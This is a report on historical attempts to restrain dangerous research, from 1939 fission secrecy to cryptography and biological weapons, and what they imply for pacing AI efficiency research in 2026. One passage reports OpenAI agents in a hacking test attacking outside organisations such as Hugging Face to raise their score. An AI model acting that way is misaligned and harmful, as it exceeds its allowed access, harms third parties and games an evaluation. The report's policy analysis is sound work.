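Scientists and governments have tried several times to hold back research they considered dangerous. These efforts were most successful when the research needed something rare, such as enriched uranium, or when very few people had to agree, and least successful with ideas that anyone could work out using mathematics and a computer. The cases below differ in what people restrained, who had to agree, which scarce input made the rule enforceable and how the effort ended.

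### Physicists and the fission results

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms with neutrons. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep further results from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his attempt from letters and interviews.

The conditions looked favourable because only two groups, at Columbia University and in Paris, were doing the key experiment, which took a powerful radioactive source and unusual skill. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading American and British physicists agreed, some of them reluctantly. But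 in April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and soon published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. That paper led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 history, points to a letter that one group had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, blames poor communication. Weart gives more weight to Joliot's own reasons. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would comply. He also feared losing money for industrial nuclear power if others published first, and a misleading press release made it seem that the Americans had already published.

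A second attempt succeeded in June 1940, as German troops were defeating France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office, so a few people could control publication. The government took no part. By then 18 months had passed since the discovery of fission, and the *Physical Review* had just printed a paper on the first step towards making plutonium. Its authors had not seen the connection with fission.

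Historians disagree about how much this secrecy achieved. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, and they withheld the result. German physicists measured a higher absorption in 1941 and chose heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

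*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. German graphite did contain too much boron, which absorbs neutrons, but a German physicist detected the boron within months. By February 1942 the German army knew about the impurity but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans succeeded because they found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could commandeer the largest graphite manufacturer. If Park and colleagues are right, Germany was held back more by a lack of pure graphite than by ignorance of the boron problem.

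The censorship also revealed that there was research to hide. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography of the physicist Georgy Flerov, he noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

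### Secrecy by law

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary restraint with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel for power. Quist explains that such information is "born classified," a rule that applies even to people who have never worked for the government. The first draft of the Act would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but Congress found the boundary between the two hard to draw and tightly controlled both.

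*The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of a history by Alex Wellerstein, concludes from that history that Restricted Data might never have existed without a well-timed leak. While Congress was drafting the law that created the category, the head of the bomb project let out news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, wanted to concentrate instead on controlling nuclear materials.

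*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the atomic bomb, tried to deduce its design from published sources. In 1946 they submitted a book that described implosion, the secret method used in the Nagasaki bomb. Officials at Los Alamos saw that they could not ask for a precise cut without confirming that the passage was right. The physicists eventually dropped the whole section on bomb design, but 30 or 40 copies of the draft were already in circulation, and the publisher had lost the list of people who had them. A treaty body that banned a new training method would face the same difficulty, because the inventors would learn from its decision that the method mattered.

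The 1979 case against *The Progressive* involved a less cooperative author. Howard Morland, a journalist without access to secret documents, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and published articles. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the trial judge temporarily banned publication. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb without a large, sophisticated industry, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and that preventing this speedup could be enough to justify the ban.

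The magazine replied that the three main concepts were already public, according to a later ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The article appeared that November, after the government dropped the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The law is still in force. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports that the government last used it on privately generated information in 2001.

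Warren noted that 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, and he took this as a sign that the information was hard to get. His own point about industry could also explain the small number, since a country that knew the design still needed the fuel, the factories and the engineers. The number of countries with the bomb is therefore weak evidence of how well the secret was kept.

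### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but biologists generally complied. The field was small, governments supplied most of its money, and the signatories included several of its leaders.

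The pause on most of this work lasted only until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead in secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab, but advised against a few of the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines for its grant holders. Private companies did not have to follow them. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the risks were lower than biologists had feared.

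In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a military laboratory in Britain to meet the guidelines' safety requirements for human genes. Its competitor Genentech, a start-up co-founded by one of the letter's signatories, built the gene from chemicals. The guidelines did not restrict synthetic genes in the same way, and Genentech made human insulin first. A treaty that listed forbidden training methods would give developers the same reason to look for an equivalent method outside the list.

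Berg later defended Asilomar as a success that earned public trust and let research continue. The historian of science Susan Wright is more critical, arguing in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists defined the problem narrowly, as one of laboratory accidents. This left out biological weapons and other social questions, and it kept decisions largely in scientists' own hands. Both accounts are compatible with the pause having worked, but they differ on whether it was a model for governing a technology or a way to avoid outside control.

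### Viruses and mirror-image bacteria

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board at first recommended leaving key details out of their papers. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. Meanwhile the board reversed its position, and both papers appeared in full. The pause worked because few laboratories could do these experiments safely and those that could had signed, but it didn't prevent the papers from being published or the work from later resuming.

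In October 2014, the American government paused its funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that people often mistakenly describe this as a pause on the research itself. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

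The definition of what the pause covered caused trouble. In 2016 the NIH decided that a project on bat coronaviruses, partly carried out in Wuhan, fell outside the pause, but it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH later accused the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, of failing to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. The requirement had the same weakness as a numerical limit on compute-equivalent gain, because researchers could learn whether they had crossed the threshold only by running the experiment.

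In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. He also suspended federal funding for such work elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing that policy. In the meantime the NIH halted dozens of projects. The order also called for a plan to cover research without federal money, which the earlier pause had not covered.

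The call to avoid mirror-image bacteria came much earlier in a technology's development. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and organisms use only one. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards creating one and gave it up. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require large investments.

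Conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed mirror bacteria in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Most participants in the debate accept that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about earlier steps, such as building a mirror-image ribosome (ribosomes make a cell's proteins), because these steps could also help produce medicines. The restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because no company was about to sell mirror bacteria.

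### Cryptography

Research on codes needs little more than mathematics and a computer. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work in secret. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical version, RSA, in 1977. To encrypt a message m, the sender calculates

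c = m^e mod n

which means raising m to the power e, dividing by n and keeping the remainder. Anyone may know e and n. Reading the message requires another number, which is very hard to find without knowing the prime factors of n.

The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, tried to slow the spread of encryption methods. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing them might violate arms-export rules. In 1978 the government used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to order George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep a patent application secret, but withdrew the order after protests. Scher lists the act as a precedent for reviewing AI research before publication.

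The NSA then sought a compromise. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part, and the agency seldom objected. When it did, its objections were easy to get around. In 1989 the NSA opposed publication of a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and the company withheld it, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

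Export controls on encryption software lasted longer but lost credibility. In the 1990s activists printed a working RSA program, only a few lines long, on T-shirts. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own cipher, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that his code was protected speech. As Scher notes, the ruling was later withdrawn and does not bind other courts. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

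Secrecy inside the agencies worked better, for a time. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, found essentially the same method as RSA in 1973, and RSA became public in 1977. By 1974 IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics published it in 1990. Secrecy delayed public discovery of the two methods by about four and sixteen years, respectively, but did not prevent it.

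### A treaty broken in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and soon afterwards expanded its own programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. The first senior insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

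The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing it, as in the whistleblower calculation, it could hardly have stayed secret for a month. Fear, loyalty and strict limits on what each person knew evidently made exposure much less likely than the calculation assumes. A state running a secret AI project could use the same methods with far fewer people.

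Why Soviet leaders took the risk remains disputed. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has suggested that American disinformation helped convince them that the United States was cheating too. If so, a way to check American compliance might have removed one of their reasons for breaking the treaty. Most of the Soviet records that could settle the question are still closed.

### The cases side by side

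| Case | What was restrained | Who had to agree | Scarce input | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | Publication | Physicists in several countries | Radioactive sources and skill | One team refused |
| Fission, 1940 | American publication | Journal editors and leading physicists | Access to a few journals | Became wartime government secrecy |
| Nuclear secrecy, from 1946 | Weapons information, including private work | Congress | Bomb fuel and heavy industry | Still law, on uncertain constitutional ground |
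| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments | A small group of biologists | Expertise and public grants | Safety rules, later relaxed |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | Experiments on airborne spread | 39 researchers | Secure laboratories | Work resumed after a year |
| US pathogen research, 2014–17 | Federal funding | The US government | Federal grants | Special review, then a new suspension in 2025 |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Creating the organism | Funders and a few laboratories | Years of costly work | Still holding |
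| Cryptography, 1977–2000 | Publication and export | Researchers, companies and courts | Almost none | Methods spread and controls loosened |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–92 | Weapons development | Treaty members | None that outsiders could monitor | Secret violation |

### Where algorithmic research fits

The search for better training methods looks most like cryptography. Many of the experiments run on eight H100s, and even hobbyists contribute. The results are also easy to pass on. Muon's central idea fits in a few lines of code, and Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Voluntary review would therefore cover only the people who chose to cooperate.

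Commercial pressure is much greater in AI than in most of the earlier cases. Joliot worried about money for a nuclear industry that did not yet exist, whereas AI companies can use a more efficient method at once. Scher compares NVIDIA, worth about $4 trillion in 2025, with the roughly $10 billion market for CFCs, the chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Those figures overstate the gap because they compare share value with sales, but Scher estimates that the AI industry is still roughly 30 times larger, so far more people stand to lose from restraint.

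Asilomar is a weaker precedent for limiting efficiency research than its fame suggests. The biologists feared that a dangerous organism would escape, so they could resume work once they had safer laboratories and weaker bacteria. A better optimiser is dangerous mainly because of what other people can later train with it, and laboratory precautions don't prevent that. So a pause on efficiency research has no obvious equivalent of the safety rules that allowed the biologists to end theirs.

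The nuclear cases become more relevant when someone tries to use an improvement at full scale. Knowing how a hydrogen bomb works did not give a country the industry to build one, just as knowing a better training method does not give a small group 100,000 chips. This protection is weaker in AI because each leaked algorithmic improvement reduces the compute that a dangerous model needs, whereas a published bomb design does not reduce the plutonium that a bomb needs.

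Only a few leading companies can afford the largest runs needed to confirm that a method works, so an agreement among them could hold back methods whose value appears only at great scale. The H5N1 pause is a fair model, because nearly everyone able to do the work could sign one letter. But the 1939 attempt failed even though only two groups led the field, because neither could be sure that the other would keep quiet. Competing AI companies would have the same worry unless inspectors could reassure them.

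An agreement that restrains only publication allows research to continue. Breit's committee kept American results from other countries while American physicists went on to build the bomb. Secrecy about training methods would likewise slow the companies that are catching up and leave the leader free to continue. The delays of four and sixteen years in cryptography show that secrecy can gain time. It would probably gain less in AI, because many more researchers work outside the leading organisations than did in cryptography in the 1970s, and AI systems can now search for methods too.

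Historians know less about scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous idea than about these famous cases, so restraint may succeed more often than the table implies. Timing seems to matter in the recorded cases. Biologists could give up mirror bacteria with little loss because nobody was close to making one. Physicists accepted censorship in 1940 only because of the war, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Szilard had foreseen the problem in 1935, when he wrote that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. Efficiency research is already past the stage when it would have been easy to give up, since companies depend on it every day, and no emergency has yet persuaded most researchers to stop.

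## Norms and voluntary commitments among AI developers

Without a treaty, restraint has to come from the developers. They could keep efficiency gains secret, delay using them, or decline to look for them. Many leading companies already keep their methods secret, mostly for commercial reasons, and in 2026 Anthropic began to delay some uses of its newest models. No large developer has announced that it will stop looking for more efficient methods.

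### What each norm would slow

Secrecy slows the spread of a method. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year and outsiders learn each method six months after the leader. Outsiders then need about 3.2 times as much compute as the leader to get the same result, so a training compute threshold remains effective against them for six months longer than it would without secrecy. In this example, the threshold remains effective no longer against the leader, and efficiency still improves tenfold a year.

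Secrecy also fails if one group finds the method and publishes it, even if all the others keep it secret. If ten groups are working on a problem and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of solving it within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

A norm against looking for efficiency gains would slow discovery. If the companies that do half of all efficiency research stopped, nobody replaced them and progress fell in proportion, every compute threshold would last twice as long. But this norm would cost companies the most. For example, a method that saved a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 would be worth about $5 billion.

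Developers can postpone the effect of an existing efficiency gain by waiting to use it. A developer can put off training a large model with its latest methods. It can also wait before using a new model for AI research, which slows the loop in which AI systems help build better ones and can also reduce later discoveries.

### When publication does harm

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) sets out a theory of when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers more if they could not have found the knowledge themselves and are able to apply it. It helps defenders more if a good countermeasure exists and they can develop and distribute it quickly. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the vendor can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers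 borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it held for AI, where many harms have no patch.

Their theory concerns misuse in general, but it can be applied to efficiency under a compute cap, with a secret project as the attacker and the regulator as the defender. The regulator cannot patch against a better optimiser. Its main countermeasure is a lower threshold, which takes time to agree on and is harder to enforce. But publication also helps the regulator see how far compute requirements have fallen, and inspectors can compare a developer's code with the published methods. A company could keep most of these benefits by reporting a gain privately to the regulator instead of publishing it.

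By this reasoning, secrecy is most useful for methods that take very large experiments to find, because few outsiders could discover them, and much less useful for ideas that a hobbyist could test on eight rented chips.

### From staged release to secrecy

OpenAI tried a publication norm in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI released only the smallest version at first, because it feared people would use the larger ones to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

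When OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model but published a paper that described the design well enough for others to copy. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The staged release therefore delayed the full model's replication by about six months at most, and it did nothing to slow research on efficiency.

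Since then, leading companies have become much more secretive about their methods. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Companies need no agreement to keep such secrets, because each protects its own lead by doing so.

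Unlike developers that keep their efficiency methods secret, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention in 2024, described the training of DeepSeek-V3 in detail that December, and released much of its code for efficient training and inference in early 2025. A company that is behind its competitors has less to lose by publishing, and it can gain recruits, users and outside improvements to its methods. As long as one capable developer publishes, others can keep secret only the methods it has not found.

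### How fast methods spread

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 without fully explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on mathematics and programming, and published its training method, ending the secrecy after about four months. That interval is an imperfect measure of how long independent discovery takes, because o1 had shown that the approach worked and OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

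Published methods can take nine months or more to reach large models. The optimiser Muon appeared in October 2024. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a larger test in February 2025 and used Muon in its Kimi K2 model that July, nine months after Muon's release. Kimi K2 also used multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had published 14 months earlier. Developers need time to test a method at scale and build it into their next model, so there would be some delay even if no developer kept its methods secret.

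Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These gaps reflect differences in chips and data as well as in methods, so secrecy alone probably gains less time than that.

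Keeping methods secret may make efficiency gains harder for outsiders. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun owed most of their gains to borrowed ideas, and they would probably have progressed far more slowly if every company and university had withheld its methods.

### The commitments of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country build AI above a certain capability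 level.

The idea gained urgency after an accident during a test of hacking ability. A group of OpenAI agents attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to raise their score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

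Amodei cited this incident on 12 September, when he called for slower progress in capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave as his other reason that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought that an extra year or two, if researchers used it to study alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

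- Each frontier company would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

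Anthropic committed to using evaluators straight away. Amodei said explicitly that pacing would not halt training or technical progress, so his plan is much weaker than the research bans in the draft treaties.

Amodei announced further steps on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit how fast AI improves itself and pace frontier AI development more generally. To limit self-improvement, it would make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

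Anthropic's own waiting period will be 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to investor pressure and adds that Amodei may lengthen it over time. The company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

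Two more delays affect models Anthropic has already trained. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Holding back a release may also slow the spread of capabilities, since competitors cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use.

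None of these measures directs researchers to stop looking for efficiency gains. The closest step is described in a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post, which says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project simulated the effect of the two main delays. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because research and development continue in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

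If efficiency improves tenfold a year, methods become about 1.3 times as efficient during a six-week delay. A training run planned for 13 weeks could then reach the same result in ten, so it would finish three weeks late instead of six. During the delay, the company could also use the chips reserved for the run for experiments or further training of existing models.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which assume that the wait remains in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. He calls both numbers for the longer wait highly uncertain.

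| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If a better model arrives every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps researchers on the older one for 16 per cent of the time. If one arrives every 30 days, the share rises to 47 per cent. This may be why the later milestone moves further in the simulation.

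The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposed rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small upgrades without waiting. The rule also would not limit research by people or older models.

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, and it is for Anthropic, because its rivals are only a few months behind. The company gives up several weeks of its lead to postpone the danger by a few days. A company that slows down alone therefore sacrifices a lot for a small public benefit, and the same sacrifice would achieve much more if its rivals slowed down too.

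### Why each company is tempted to cheat

This problem can be described as a game between two companies, each of which chooses whether to restrain its research or continue at full speed. The table gives made-up payoffs for one company, where higher numbers are better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company restrains | 3 | 1 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains a point by continuing. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

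Now suppose the companies agree to hold back, and let q be the chance that one of them would notice if the other cheated. If the victim then resumes its own research, the cheat ends up with 2 instead of 4. Cheating pays on average

4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q

while restraint pays 3, so cheating is worthwhile only if q is below one half. Embedded evaluators would raise q. A legal duty would add a penalty F and reduce the average return from cheating to 4 − (2 + F)q. With a penalty of 3 points, a one-in-five chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

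The chance of detecting a violation depends on what the companies promise. An evaluator inside a company would almost certainly notice a large pretraining run, and could check usage records to see whether researchers had begun working with a new model too early. A promise not to look for better optimisers would be much harder to check, because the experiments can be tiny. An agreement also becomes more fragile as more companies join. If each of five companies has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent.

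The payoffs may be too pessimistic. A company that feared losing control of AI might rate racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to restrain itself as long as its rival did the same, and would need reassurance about its rival's restraint more than the threat of punishment. Anthropic's conditional offer in June fits this. But outsiders cannot tell whether such an offer is sincere, since a company that wanted to race could make the same offer and trust that its rivals would never meet the condition.

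### What evaluators can add

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary evaluators would make a company much more likely to be caught. Amodei compares them with the officials who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those officials because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees around them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the evaluators would probably end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

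His argument applies less strongly to simple facts. Evaluators have a lot of room to interpret evidence in a company's favor when judging whether a model is safe, but little when checking whether a pretraining run began before January. They may therefore be more useful for checking delays than for approving models. They would still need the right to publish their findings, and a company that invites them voluntarily can ask them to leave.

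Other companies would also have to accept evaluators. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry, but companies face no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just occasional decisions to slow down.

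### Antitrust limits on coordination

American AI companies that agree to pause development may break the law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few types without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and courts could see a promise among AI companies to stop developing and releasing products as one of these.

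Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model shows dangerous capabilities in tests, and others with similar models then pause too. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact but still restrains competitors jointly. A formal pact carries the most risk because the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

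Safety might not be an accepted defence to an antitrust claim. An engineering association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might treat an argument based on catastrophic AI risks more generously, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

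Anthropic can decide on its own to keep a method secret or wait 14 days with little antitrust risk. A joint promise among companies not to look for efficiency gains would probably be among the hardest to defend, because it would keep their costs, and perhaps their prices, higher than they would be under competition.

The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on behalf of paying users nationwide. The plaintiffs point to public replies in which Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei on the day the essay appeared. They argue that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money, though they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

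Governments could remove the obstacle in several ways. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that federal agencies issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety work instead of condemning it outright. He thought the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A statute could also impose penalties, which voluntary promises lack.

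An exemption looks unlikely for now. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad one, which the Trump administration saw as an attempt to shut out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said he would never agree to one. On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Altman has said the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin.

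### Too weak or harmful

Several critics think Anthropic's commitments fall far short. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He also prefers a cap on the compute companies use for AI research, which would directly limit discovery. Amodei is open to such a cap but favours blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making AI safer.

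Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the commitments. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors will copy, and admits that a leading company is best placed to do this but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the example isn't worth the speedup. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company's earlier call to slow down was genuine. The November delays are some evidence against his view, because Anthropic lost time and sales.

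Others fear that pacing would do harm. President Trump rejected the September proposals and said that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the Washington Examiner, had already argued that the regulation Amodei wanted would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. Karpf, who wants stricter government control, also suspects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but these objections are a reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the rules.

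Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, carefully examines the arguments for and against restraint. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it, and that anyone who accepts that humanity might need to slow down to survive, yet rejects any slowdown, is in effect planning to die if that need arises. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would use a lot of restraint, and he especially favours building the ability to slow down before anyone knows whether it will be necessary.

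He has doubts about how restraint would work in practice. He expects algorithmic progress to be much harder to restrain than access to compute, which would gradually weaken any limit on chips. International control could also concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. If a joint body had to approve new models, its members might have to share their algorithms, which would spread the methods the restraint was meant to contain. A clumsy effort could also provoke a backlash without improving safety.

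Carlsmith also warns of an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that reaches society all at once when restraint ends. A treaty that capped compute but not research would carry the same risk. Voluntary delays to large training runs carry it too, because no company has yet promised to do less efficiency research during a delay.

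## How limits on algorithms compare with limits on hardware

Governments can limit chips more easily than algorithms, because chips come from a few factories and need buildings and power. But a limit on chips weakens as algorithms improve, and a published discovery is much harder to take back than a chip. The table compares limits on chips with limits on algorithms.

| | AI chips | Training methods |
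| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical footprint | Buildings, power lines and cooling | Ordinary computers and notes |
| Suppliers | A few factories | Thousands of researchers and, increasingly, AI systems |
| Counting | Separate objects with a known speed | No natural unit |
| Cost of a copy | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing |
| Reversing a loss of control | Difficult | Almost impossible |
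| Harm to legitimate use | Less computing for all kinds of users | Less freedom to research and publish |

### Tracking chips

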